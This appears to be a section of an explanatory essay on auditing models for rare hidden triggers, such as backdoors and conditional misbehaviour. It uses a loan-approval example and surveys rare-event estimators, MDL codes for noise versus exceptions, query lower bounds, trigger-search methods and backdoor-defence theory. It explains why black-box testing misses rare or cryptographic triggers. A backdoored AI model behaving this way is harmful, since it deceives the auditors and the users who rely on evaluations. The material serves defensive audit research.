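Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a distribution that makes the target more common, then correct the estimate by multiplying each success by the ratio of the input's original probability to its new one. Suppose the loan auditor raised the frequency of each of the three trigger attributes from 4.6% to 50%. One query in eight would be a hit, and each hit would count as (0.046/0.5)³ ≈ 0.00078 of a success, which gives the correct estimate of about 1 in 10,000. But she would need to know which attributes to raise. Wu and Hilton find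 promising tokens with gradients, which show how a change in the input would affect the target's logit. Their first method, ITGIS, changes the probability of each token independently. The second, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens that produce the target only when they appear together.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity, so they don't need to find an input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) records the activations, the numbers inside the network, just before the network computes the logits. It splits each of the n recordings into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, giving n² artificial recordings. It then counts how many of these would produce the target. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD)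 is a simple baseline that fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

To score an estimate r of a true probability p, they used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/r − ln(p/r) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities and is zero for a perfect estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalizes underestimating a danger more than overestimating it by the same factor. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

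| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and MHIS overtook ITGIS on the larger models, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, yet the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

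The comparison also depended on a correction that would be unavailable in practice. The loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed the need for this correction with a new loss:

∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from p to r

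The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when r is zero. α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At about 1.5, it penalises an estimate that is too low by some factor as much as one that is too high by the same factor, and higher values penalise underestimates more. With α at 2 and ε at zero, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu can also apply a rarity premium γ when averaging over targets, which gives an event 10^γ times the weight of one that is ten times as likely. For audits of catastrophic risk, they suggest an α between 3 and 6 and a γ between 1 and 2.

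They also introduced a new estimator, GA-AMLS, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 recorded activations and scores each by how close the target token comes to having the highest logit. It keeps roughly the top 40%, copies them to restore the original number, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below that group's cutoff. It repeats this with a higher cutoff each time until the target token has the highest logit. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. At 40% a round, it takes about 23 rounds to reach a probability of one in a billion.

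Parulekar and Liu tested it on the same models and distributions, without a rarity premium. The table shows average losses, which can be compared only when α is the same.

| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

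Without the correction, importance sampling fell from first place to last because it often found no successful input and returned zero. The size of its losses depends on ε, which sets the penalty for returning zero. The ranking of the other two methods depends on the consequences of an error. GA-AMLS was usually closer to the truth, but QLD tended to overestimate, which is safer when underestimates carry the heavier penalty.

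The near tie on the two-layer model came from one input distribution, made up of hexadecimal characters. Without it, the average loss at α = 1.5 would be about 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD. GA-AMLS assumes a distribution of activations, and its estimates on the hexadecimal inputs are very sensitive to which distribution is assumed. In a check on 12 tokens, 8% of its estimates were at least a thousand times too low with the standard setting, compared with 92% when the assumed distribution was a bell curve.

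The true probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a one-in-a-billion probability occurs only about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the least certain targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, though it kept its lead when they gave rarer events more weight. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token. No one has shown that either method works on models as large as those companies now deploy.

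All these methods require somebody to name the output in advance, and they return its probability without revealing the condition that causes the output. Importance sampling comes closest to revealing it, since each success is an actual input that the auditor could examine by removing one attribute at a time. QLD and GA-AMLS provide no such input, and the activations that GA-AMLS finds may not correspond to any possible text.

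For the loan model, "approve" and "refuse" are both common outputs, so the rare event to estimate is a disagreement between the model and the main rule. With access to the model's internals, the auditor could combine the model and the rule into one program that outputs "agree" or "disagree", and estimate how often it outputs "disagree". An estimate of 1 in 10,000 would indicate that the main rule was incomplete and that she needed about 23,000 ordinary queries for a 90% chance of seeing a reversal. She would still have to find the three attributes before she could write the branch.

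## Whether a deviant answer is noise or an exception

People who favour pruning and people who favour written exceptions disagree first about whether the answers a short description leaves unexplained are accidents or would recur. If the auditor has sent 10,000 applications and one answer breaks her main rule, her record looks the same whether the model gave that answer or a clerk mistyped it.

### The verdict depends on the code

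Quinlan and Rivest note that a code reflects its user's prior probabilities. Two auditors with the same record can therefore disagree about whether an answer is noise just because they encode errors differently.

A poor choice of code can also lead to bad predictions. Quinlan (1994), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories*, reported that one common way of applying MDL can select theories that predict badly when they name a class instead of giving it a probability. He gave examples from artificial data and a real application, and found that adding a simple bias made MDL more useful.

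The auditor's own list of exceptions can mislead her in a similar way. Suppose the model reverses 50 of its answers in a group of 100 applications, and another 50 among the remaining 9,900. A rule that predicts a reversal for every application in the group removes 50 errors from the description but introduces 50 new ones. Listing the positions of the 100 errors still takes about 803 bits, and stating the rule adds to that length. The shortest description therefore leaves the rule out, although a reversal is about a hundred times as likely inside the group as outside it.

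In *A New MDL Measure for Robust Rule Induction (Extended Abstract)*, Pfahringer (1995) proposed a measure for rule sets that was meant to avoid the reported problems. Pfahringer's remedy in *Compression-Based Pruning of Decision Lists* is to encode errors separately for the cases each rule covers, instead of pooling them across the whole rule set.

In *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)*, Quinlan (1995) called his earlier bias an ad hoc penalty and developed a new encoding with similar benefits. He added the encoding to C4.5rules and tested it on 25 real-world data sets, where it improved accuracy by a small but useful amount. The small gain fits Pfahringer's experience that C4.5rules already learned reliably with the criticised formula, though its rule sets seemed too complex.

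Cohen (1997), in *Rule induction on large noisy data sets*, the patent application for RIPPER, writes this encoding out. The sender first states the total number of errors, which takes log₂(T + 1) bits for T cases. He then identifies the errors in the larger of two groups, the cases that the rules cover and those they don't, as if half of all errors fell there. The receiver can work out how many errors remain for the other group. Picking out k cases from n at an expected rate p takes

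S(n, k, p) = k · log₂(1/p) + (n − k) · log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits.

For the group of 100 applications, identifying the errors takes about 836 bits without the rule and 553 with it. The difference of about 283 bits is enough to state a dozen branches of the auditor's usual length.

Assuming that errors divide evenly slightly penalises lopsided descriptions. In a large sample, each error takes about 0.28 bits more than it would if the code used the true rate when all the errors fall in the larger group, and about 0.72 bits more when they all fall in a small group. A trigger planted by fraudsters may well be lopsided, because they want only approvals, but less than a bit per hit will rarely change whether a rare branch is judged to be noise or an exception. In the Weka toolkit, *RuleStats* computes these lengths and lets programmers replace the even division with another expected share.

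### One reversed application under four codes

To compare the codes on the hidden trigger, suppose the auditor labels each of her 10,000 applications "normal" or "reversed" and considers a rule that predicts "reversed" when the three attributes occur together. The table shows the case where the rule is correct and there are no other errors.

| Code | Bits to state the rule | Bits saved with one, two and three hits | Hits needed |
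|---|---|---|---|
| One list of exceptions | 23.3 | 13.3, 25.6, 37.3 | 2 |
| Quinlan's 1995 code, with rule lengths halved as in RIPPER | about 13 | 15.0, 28.0, 40.3 | 1 |
| Pfahringer's full formula | 31.7 | 12.3, 24.0, 35.3 | 3 |
| Pfahringer's simplified formula | 0 | 12.3, 24.0, 35.3 | 1 |

With one hit, the reversal counts as noise under the first and third codes but is worth a rule under the other two. RIPPER's other checks might still remove that rule. When deleting rules, RIPPER also takes the shortcut of assuming that no later rule covers the cases a deleted rule leaves behind. The programmers who documented Weka's version call this assumption bizarre.

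Pfahringer arrived at the simplified formula after the full one failed on small data sets. He started from the rules that C4.5rules had learned and deleted conditions or whole rules as long as the total length did not increase. This worked well on data sets with more than 1,000 cases, but the error rate rose from 7.8% to 27.8% on a set of soybean diseases and from 14.9% to 33.3% on a set of 57 labour settlements. He suspected the samples were too small to outweigh the length of the rules. When he counted each case in a medical data set ten times, the difference from C4.5rules was no longer significant.

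He then stopped counting the length of the conditions altogether. Each rule still adds bits, because with two classes it takes log₂(N + 1) bits to state that a rule covering N cases makes no errors. The rule lists produced with the simplified formula were never significantly less accurate than those from C4.5rules, and in most domains they were about half as complex.

It handled noise poorly. On one artificial problem, the pruned lists contained an average of 24 tests when every label was correct and 81 when Pfahringer had flipped 20% of the labels. With the same noise, the full formula left only 17 tests. A code that accepts the auditor's branch after one hit will also accept rules for many answers that are just noise, so it suits her only if she has another reason to think her record contains few of them.

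### Separate reliabilities for covered and uncovered cases

Sharma and colleagues let the user state how much noise to expect. Their description combines an ordinary logic program with two probabilities. One is the chance that a case covered by the program has the property, and the other is the chance that an uncovered case lacks it. Both must be above one half.

In their example of the primes, which takes 17.5 bits in all, the prior for each reliability is a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 1. This is roughly equivalent to having already seen ten successes and one failure, and gives an expected reliability of about 0.91. The program covers all three examples but is wrong about the number 3, so the first reliability is 0.88. No example falls outside the program, so the second reliability, 0.86, depends only on the prior and the estimation rule.

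The sender must also state how many examples the program covers, because the receiver uses different probabilities for covered and uncovered examples. An accurate program should cover about as many examples as there are positive ones. If we assume a 10% chance of misclassifying each example, the chance that the program covers both positive examples and the negative one is 0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.081, which takes 3.6 bits to state. If the number 3 had also been a positive example, the chance would have been 0.729, which takes about 0.5 bits. The deviant answer therefore adds about 3.2 bits to the statement of coverage, on top of the 3.1 bits for its label.

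The number of covered examples minus the number of positive ones equals the number of false positives minus the number of false negatives. The coverage penalty is therefore larger when the errors are mostly of one kind, much as in Quinlan's 1995 encoding.

The prior strongly affects how many bits each unexplained answer takes. Sharma and colleagues set the first parameter to 1,000,000 for tasks without noise, so they expected about one error in a million, and to 5,000 for noisy tasks. Suppose an auditor uses the stronger prior and then finds ten deviant answers in 10,000. The prior outweighs her data, so she estimates an error rate of only about 1 in 100,000, and each unexplained answer takes about 16.5 bits. If she estimated the rate from her data alone, each would take about 10 bits. She would therefore look harder for an explanation under the stronger prior, which is reasonable only if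 she has grounds for trusting the record.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that having to specify this prior is a limitation. Their method showed no significant advantage over the literals-plus-errors score when they added between 10% and 50% noise, and they suspect that an overly optimistic prior caused this.

The auditor faces another difficulty because the whole program shares the two reliabilities. If the main rule is right 99% of the time when it predicts an approval, a rare branch that also predicts approvals is assigned the same 99%, even if it has never failed. Pfahringer's codes, by contrast, keep a separate record for each rule.

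### Rare classes and rare exceptions

In most of their experiments, Sharma and colleagues compared the scores themselves, not complete learning systems. For each task they generated 10,000 random programs of up to five rules, then tested the program that each score ranked best. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

They tested unbalanced data with training sets of 20 and 50 examples, in which the share of positive examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. Their score gave higher average accuracy in all 12 combinations of size and share, significantly so in 11. In separate tests with an approximate version of the score and a proper search, the average gain was 9.2 percentage points when all the examples were positive and 25.9 when all were negative.

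Much of this advantage comes from a penalty that doesn't apply to the auditor, who picks her own queries. When all the examples are positive, a program that covers everything makes no errors and is very short, so it has the best literals-plus-errors score. Sharma and colleagues' score also counts the bits needed to specify which of the covered cases appeared as examples. Picking out 20 examples takes about 337 bits if the program covers a million possible cases, and none if it covers only those 20.

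The results on small samples also carry over only partly. The largest gain, 6.8 percentage points, came from training on a single example. In that case, Sharma and colleagues' preference for general conditions added 6.6 points compared with a prior that treated all conditions alike, but it made no significant difference with more examples. That preference would count against a trigger whose conditions somebody had picked because they were rare.

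The rare classes in these experiments were not very rare. Whenever both classes were present, the smaller one made up at least a fifth of the training examples. A rare exception inside a common class is a different problem, and missing it would barely lower balanced accuracy. If the model reverses one answer in 10,000, and the reversals are spread evenly across approvals and refusals, a description that misses every reversal still scores about 99.99%. If the auditor instead labels answers "normal" and "reversed", a program that never predicts a reversal scores only 50%. But then only one example in 10,000 would be positive, a far smaller share than in any of these tests where both classes were present.

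### Sending the same application again

With all these codes, the auditor judges the deviant answer from the existing sample alone. The compression test of Srinivasan and colleagues has the same limit, since it needs several exceptions with something in common. The auditor can also send the reversed application again.

Suppose she assumes an error rate of 0.01, sends the application five times and gets a reversed answer each time. If she treats these answers as noise, she has to encode five errors, each of which takes about 6.6 bits more than a correct prediction, for a total of about 33 extra bits. Storing the application as an exception takes 13.3 bits, enough to point to one of the 10,000 in her table, and so saves about 20 bits.

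Suppose one application in 10,000 is a true exception and 1% of recorded answers are wrong by accident. By the same calculation, an accident is about 100 times as likely as an exception after one reversed answer. The odds are about even after two reversed answers, 97 to 1 in favour of an exception after three, and about 950,000 to 1 after five. If only one of the five answers is reversed, storing the exception corrects one error and creates four, so the auditor should treat that answer as noise.

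At a 1% error rate, 10,000 queries produce about 100 accidental deviations besides the one true reversal. Repeating all 101 applications once leaves about two still deviating, the true reversal and one accident. A few more repeats will almost certainly separate them. The auditor needs little more than 100 extra queries, whereas she might need tens of thousands to find more hits by chance.

However, repeating the application doesn't justify the general branch. The 33 bits exceed the branch's 23.3, but storing the application takes only 13.3 and explains the same five answers. The two descriptions differ on applications the auditor hasn't sent. To justify the branch, she needs different applications that share the condition, and two are enough under the exception-list code.

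The auditor also has to watch how the description refers to a stored case, because a reader without her table would need the whole application spelled out. For an application with seven of the 100 rare attributes, that takes about 37 bits under a code matched to their frequencies. Six repeats would save enough bits to offset that, but the 23.3-bit branch would then look like the better choice from the start, even though 14 different branches fit equally well. Repeats, like weighted copies, add no evidence about which attributes caused the reversal, so the auditor should count each distinct application once when she weighs a general branch.

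### When the model answers at random

The calculation assumes that an exception recurs every time. Language models usually choose each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can get different answers. A deviant answer that appears three times in ten is neither a recording error nor a fixed exception.

Suppose a model writes insecure code 30% of the time for a certain prompt, compared with 1% for ordinary prompts. If the prompt is run five times, there is a 17% chance that the behaviour never appears and only a 0.2% chance that it appears every time. Usually it appears once or twice, so a description that can only predict "secure" or "insecure" makes the fewest errors by predicting "secure". The insecure answers then look like noise, although they are 30 times as common as for ordinary prompts.

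A description that states probabilities can capture it. Replacing a predicted rate of 1% with the true 30% saves an average of

0.3 · log₂(0.30/0.01) + 0.7 · log₂(0.70/0.99) ≈ 1.1 bits per answer.

Identifying one of 10,000 prompts takes 13.3 bits, and specifying one of eight possible rates takes another 3. The exception therefore needs about 15 repeats to be worth stating, but one that recurs every time needs only three. Sharma and colleagues' probabilities wouldn't help here, because they apply only when a rule's prediction is right more than half the time.

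Many systems let the user turn sampling off, so that the model always takes the most probable next word. The answers then vary much less, but a behaviour that has a 30% chance of appearing under sampling may never appear. An auditor who wants to know what users will encounter should keep the users' sampling settings and repeat each prompt more times.

### Errors that recur and exceptions that vanish

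A recording error can also be repeatable. A clerk may misread the same unusual phrase every time, or a program that sorts answers into "approve" and "refuse" may misclassify it. Measurement errors often recurred in the telephone network that Danyluk and Provost studied. If one application in 1,000 produces a repeatable recording error and one in 10,000 produces a true reversal, the recording error is ten times as likely. Repeating the test through the same channel won't change those odds, so the auditor has to check in some other way, such as by reading the model's original answer.

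Stored answers create a similar problem. If the lender's system saves its first decision on an application and returns it whenever the same application comes in again, five identical answers contain no more information than one.

An auditor can also mistake an exception for noise when the model responds to something missing from the record. Suppose the model checks whether it is the weekend using the system's clock rather than the application form. The auditor sees a reversal on Saturday, repeats the application five times on Monday and gets five normal answers. Under the noise model, those answers are strong evidence that the reversal was an accident, but it would return the following Saturday. The same could happen with a condition based on an earlier message in the conversation. To repeat a query, the auditor has to restore everything the system might have responded to, and may not know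 what that includes.

### A test for a given system

The auditor can therefore test whether pruning is justified for a particular system. She would take all 101 applications with deviant answers, add 101 that received normal answers as a comparison group, and send each one five times. She would mix the two groups in random order, start a fresh session for each query, restore the original date and settings as far as she can, and keep both the model's raw answers and the clerk's entries. This takes 1,010 queries, about a tenth as many as in the original sample.

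The comparison group shows how often answers deviate by accident. If that rate is 1%, the chance that an application with no true exception deviates in at least three of five repeats is about 1 in 100,000. Among 100 such applications, the chance that at least one does is about 1 in 1,000. An application whose answer the model always reverses will almost always meet this threshold.

Five repeats are too few for a model that samples its answers. Suppose a case is repeated 30 times and counts as an exception if at least four answers deviate. A behaviour that occurs 30% of the time then counts as an exception in 99% of cases, and the chance that at least one of 100 accidental cases does is about 2%. This test takes 6,060 queries.

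If no application passes and the raw answers match the record, the deviations were probably accidents, and the auditor can prune any rules that describe only them. If one application passes, she should keep it as an exception even when a branch would be too long according to the score. The test also makes the branch easier to justify in the next comparison of descriptions, because once the auditor has corrected the 100 accidental entries, she needs only two different hits under the exception-list code instead of four.

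## Whether queries can reach a rare trigger

Repeating a query, removing one attribute at a time and giving a case extra weight can be used only after the auditor has seen a reversed answer. Until then, a branch for the exception saves no bits under any scoring rule. People who want to write exceptions into the description, or weigh them by their consequences, therefore need queries that reach the trigger.

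If a share q of the query distribution meets the trigger, the chance that n independent queries all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

With 10,000 queries, the chance that every query misses the trigger is about 37% if the trigger occurs once in 10,000 applications and 99% if it occurs once in a million. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) shows that if each query has probability q of hitting the trigger, the first hit comes after 1/q queries on average, and about ln(1/η)/q queries keep the chance of missing it entirely below η. To be 95% sure of a hit, the auditor needs about 30,000 queries for the more common trigger and 3 million for the rarer one. If all 10,000 answers are normal, she can rule out, at 95% confidence, only triggers more common than about 3 in 10,000.

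Better statistics can't reveal a reversal whose trigger no query has met, because a model with the reversal and a model without it will have given identical answers. Srivastava uses this to prove a lower limit on the error of any estimate of the harm a model will do in use. The worst-case expected error after n queries is at least (δL/4)(1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance that a query meets the trigger, δ is the trigger's share of real cases, and L is the extra loss per triggered case, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the trigger occurs in one query in a million but in 10% of real applications, because fraudsters use it, and each reversal loses the whole loan. After 10,000 queries, any estimate of the average loss still has a worst-case expected error of at least about 2.5 percentage points.

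### Making up queries instead of drawing them

These figures assume that the auditor samples applications as they normally occur, but she can also invent them. Suppose the trigger requires three attributes to be present, and the lender's system accepts any combination. An application with all 100 attributes then meets the trigger, whichever three it uses. If the answer is reversed, she can remove attributes in blocks, halving the candidates for one of the three with each query. Finding each attribute takes at most seven queries, so she can identify the whole trigger with about 22.

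If the trigger might also require some attributes to be absent, she can include each attribute with a probability of one half. Each application then has a 1 in 8 chance of meeting any given three-attribute condition. There are about 1.3 million such conditions, and 140 of these applications have a 99% chance of meeting all of them between them.

The loan trigger is therefore rare only among ordinary applications. The system may reject contradictory combinations, such as both renting and owning one's only home, and the main rule may fail on strange applications for reasons unrelated to the trigger. But an auditor who sends only typical cases is much less likely to reach the trigger.

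This advantage shrinks quickly as the condition gets longer. If the trigger specifies 20 attributes, only about one in a million of the half-and-half applications meets it. For the 12-character string, there is hardly any advantage, because a prompt of 100,000 random characters contains fewer than 100,000 of the 5.4 × 10²³ possible strings.

An auditor can also use earlier answers to guide the search. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes a method for auditors who can only query a model and have little data. It uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate trigger, usually keeps changes that improve a score, and occasionally accepts one that lowers it to avoid getting stuck. The output includes the trigger, the answer it produces and how often it succeeds. Its developers tested the method against eight kinds of attack across five model architectures and five data sets, and report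 that it outperformed other detection methods, some of which had more access.

A guided search can beat guessing only if near misses score better than random candidates. In the loan model, an application with two of the three attributes gets the same normal answer as one with none, so the auditor can't tell from the answers which applications are closer to the trigger. Srivastava analyses an extreme case in which a random hash function decides which inputs are triggers. Each new query has the same chance q of success whatever the earlier answers were, so n queries succeed with a probability of at most nq. For a one-in-a-million trigger, 10,000 queries have at most a 1% chance of success, however the auditor chooses them. Cryptographic constructions can make a trigger infeasible to find with queries.

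### A language model as the prior

Many hidden conditions fall between simple combinations of listed attributes and conditions as patternless as a hash. To search for them, an auditor needs a prior, meaning some idea of which programs are plausible. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, get one from a language model. They show the model a few inputs and outputs of an unknown program, ask it to write a program that fits, and use the probability it gives to each piece of code as the prior.

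Chan and Cotterell also need a way to decide when two programs count as the same. No algorithm can tell in general whether two programs agree on every input, so they draw a finite sample of inputs, S, and group programs that give the same outputs on all of S. This step uses no queries, because it runs only the candidate programs.

In each round, the search picks the input in S that should reveal the most about which class is right. If the target program is deterministic, the expected information equals the entropy of the predicted answer. A query yields one bit if the candidates split evenly between two answers, and almost nothing if nearly all of them agree. The search sends the chosen input to the target and discards every program that predicted a different answer. When too few candidates remain, it prompts the language model for more, showing it all the answers so far, and reweights the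 new candidates so that they still follow the original prior. It stops once one class holds more than half the total probability, and returns a program from that class.

Let P be the starting probability of the target's class, and suppose it is no more than one half. If every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits, the number of queries T satisfies

T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2P))⌋ + 1

The information a query is guaranteed to give is minus the logarithm of the probability of its most likely answer. If P is 1 in 1,000 and each answer gives at least one bit, nine queries are enough.

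The formula doesn't contain q, the share of inputs on which the programs differ. Random testing needs a number of answers that grows as 1/q, but here the target answers only the few inputs the search selects. S must still be large, since it has to contain an input on which the programs differ, but a large S takes computing time instead of queries. This seems to let the auditor avoid the miss probability.

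### Why the search would stop before the trigger

Chan and Cotterell also prove that the search returns a program from the wrong class if and only if some class with more prior probability than the target's class fits every query made. They don't apply the theorem to hidden triggers, but its consequences for the loan model are easy to derive.

If no application in S meets the trigger, the main rule alone and the main rule with the correct branch agree on all of S and count as one program. The search may return either. Chan and Cotterell use 64 inputs in their main experiments. If the auditor drew 64 ordinary applications, the chance that at least one met the trigger would be about 0.6%.

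Suppose S does contain such an application. The branch adds about 23 bits, so under a simplicity prior the program that includes it is about ten million times less probable than the main rule. If these are the only candidates left, the application that separates them would yield an expected 2 to 3 millionths of a bit. The search never sends it, because the main rule's class already holds far more than half of the probability. That class also fits every ordinary application, so by the theorem the search returns the wrong program. It would avoid this error only if it sent the trigger application for another reason, such as a disagreement among other candidates.

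The query bound doesn't prevent this, because the answer to that application is guaranteed to provide only about 0.14 millionths of a bit, which makes the limit about 160 million queries. The accuracy guarantee doesn't prevent it either. It resembles the Occam bound, with the prior probability in place of the length, and for a 17-bit main rule and 64 inputs it allows an error rate of up to 23%.

A language model's prior probably gives familiar special cases, such as a check for an empty list, much more weight than a strict penalty on length would. But familiarity doesn't favour one arbitrary set of three attributes over another. Sampling is a further obstacle because the search examined only about 110 programs per problem. If each program had a one-in-ten-million chance of containing the right branch, the search would have had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it.

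The same method could work well with a different prior and S. Suppose the auditor gives half of her prior probability to three-attribute reversals and fills S with invented applications that have many attributes. Many of the queries then split the candidates fairly evenly, so around 20 answers can identify the trigger. She would have to list all 161,700 conditions instead of sampling a few dozen programs, but a computer can easily list that many. A learner finds a rare branch this quickly only if somebody has already considered that kind of branch likely.

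### How the search performed

Chan and Cotterell tested their method on *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reconstructing hidden programs. It consists of 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines, ranging from beginners' exercises to competition problems. An agent based on a language model sees some inputs and outputs of a hidden function, chooses further inputs and writes a program that should behave the same way. In the standard setting, the agent starts with 10 examples and can see at most 30 in all. It can also make up to two submissions to a testing oracle, which looks for an input on which the program and the hidden function differ and, if it finds one, returns it as a counterexample.

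Chan and Cotterell compared their search with this agent on six language models, starting from either 1 or 10 examples. They used the version of the benchmark that hides the functions' names. The agent kept its two calls to the oracle, while the search had none. The table shows the share of functions that each reconstructed correctly.

| Language model | Agent, 1 example | Search, 1 example | Agent, 10 examples | Search, 10 examples |
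|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 16.6% | 12.5% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 21.2% | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.8% | 22.9% | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 33.4% | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.4% | 24.0% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 17.0% | 26.4% | 22.6% |

The search did better on five of the models, by up to 22 percentage points, and in most settings it needed fewer examples. It did worse on Ministral 8B from either starting point. With one starting example, 40% of the Ministral runs ended because no sampled program fitted the answers, and another 42% ended with a wrong program.

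Every model often settled on a wrong program, doing so in 34% to 63% of runs with one starting example. Chan and Cotterell trace this largely to miscalibrated priors. For all six models, the class with the highest prior probability was correct far less often than that probability implied, so the search stopped too early. Runs that returned a program had seen only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the starting one, and one or two queries are unlikely to reveal a rare branch.

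Choosing queries well affected accuracy less than the theory might suggest. The most informative queries guaranteed about twice as many bits of information as random ones and saved about one example per run, but accuracy differed by at most 6 percentage points across the four selection methods for any model. Accuracy depended more on whether the sampled programs included a correct one, and it was still rising at 256 sampled programs, the largest number tested.

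Chan and Cotterell varied the size of S from 2 to 256 inputs on three of the models, and the results matched the theory's prediction. With a small S, programs that behaved differently elsewhere fell into the same class, so the search often settled on the target's class but returned a program that failed the final test. With a larger S, the search reached the target's class less often, but the program it returned was more likely to be correct. For the loan model, even 256 ordinary applications would have a 2.5% chance of including one that hits the trigger.

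### Why an oracle can find what queries miss

The oracle has a great advantage over the auditor because it has both programs. Suppose she submits her main rule and the lender's model is ordinary code. A testing tool can read the trigger condition in the code, construct an application that meets it and return it as a counterexample. The difficulty depends on how hard the condition is to satisfy, not on whether it applies to one application in 10,000 or one in a trillion. With random queries, the chance of success is proportional to how often the condition applies.

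A fixed set of examples can miss many errors, as the results on CodeARC show. Wei and colleagues examined the first program that o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in early 2025, wrote for each problem. The program reproduced all ten starting examples in 67.6% of cases but passed the oracle in only 38.9%. In the 28.7% of cases that make up the difference, the oracle found an input on which the program was wrong.

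In one case, a model had to reconstruct a function that checks whether all the items in a list are different. Its first program compared the items in pairs and reproduced all the examples. The oracle then returned a counterexample, a list containing items that Python cannot store in a set. The hidden function raised an error on this list, but the model's program did not. The model inferred from this that the hidden function used a set, and corrected its program.

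Extra queries also helped. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit on examples from 10 to 30, o3-mini's success rate rose from 51.3% to 56.1%. More calls to the oracle also consistently improved results for the four models tested this way. The test functions had ordinary edge cases and no planted triggers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an oracle would find a backdoor. An oracle can also miss a difference, since no tool can decide equivalence for all programs.

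The auditor cannot get such an oracle through queries alone. The testing tool would need the lender's code, and she could then look for the branch herself. If the model is a neural network, even full access may not be enough, because the weights contain no line of code for the condition.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

The lender may not need to find the trigger in advance if it can recognise a triggered application when somebody submits one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender.

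The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from some class of functions. A random input from that distribution then becomes the trigger. The attacker replaces the original with a backdoored function from the same class. The two functions must give different answers on the trigger but may differ on at most a share ε of inputs. Finally, the defender receives a complete description of one function, together with one input. With equal probability, these are the original function and a random input, or the backdoored function and the trigger. The defender has to say which pair it received.

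The trigger has to be random because, if the attacker could choose both functions after seeing it, nothing would distinguish the original function from the backdoored one. For example, a model that refuses tenants who apply at weekends could be a backdoored version of a model that accepts them, or the reverse.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can use learning to detect the backdoor. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the function's outputs and uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input. The backdoor affects so few inputs that a sample this size has about a four-in-five chance of containing none of them, in which case the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and reports a backdoor if the majority prediction differs from the function's actual output on the suspicious input.

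Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger, where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class and Θ omits a constant factor. Reliable defence is therefore possible exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. The same dimension determines how many examples a learner needs, so in this setting defence is as hard as learning. A rarer trigger is harder to find with queries but easier to recognise when it appears as an input, because the defender can learn from larger samples without encountering it.

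For the loan model, the class of all two-attribute main rules with at most one three-attribute reversal has about 26 billion members, so its dimension is at most 34. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the defender uses samples of 2,000 applications, and the constants in the proof give a confidence of about 95%.

The auditor's pruned description could do the same job, even though it misleads a reader by leaving out the trigger. If the lender runs the main rule alongside the model, the two will disagree on every reversed application, and somebody can check each one before the lender pays out. This works well only if the main rule closely matches the model on ordinary applications. If it mispredicts 1% of the model's ordinary answers, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real reversal.

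Defence and learning are no longer equivalent when computing power is limited. The general strategy above takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but that the converse is false. Their counterexample is somewhat artificial and assumes that programs can consult a shared random function.

Defence is also faster than learning in a more natural case: decision trees of moderate size on uniformly random inputs. The defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that an input reaches, which takes no more time than running the tree once. A tree with s leaves sends at most a fraction s · 2^−k of random inputs to leaves at depth k or deeper, so an input that reaches a very deep leaf is suspicious.

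Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size. An attacker can obscure the circuit so that the defender cannot tell whether it has a backdoor, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

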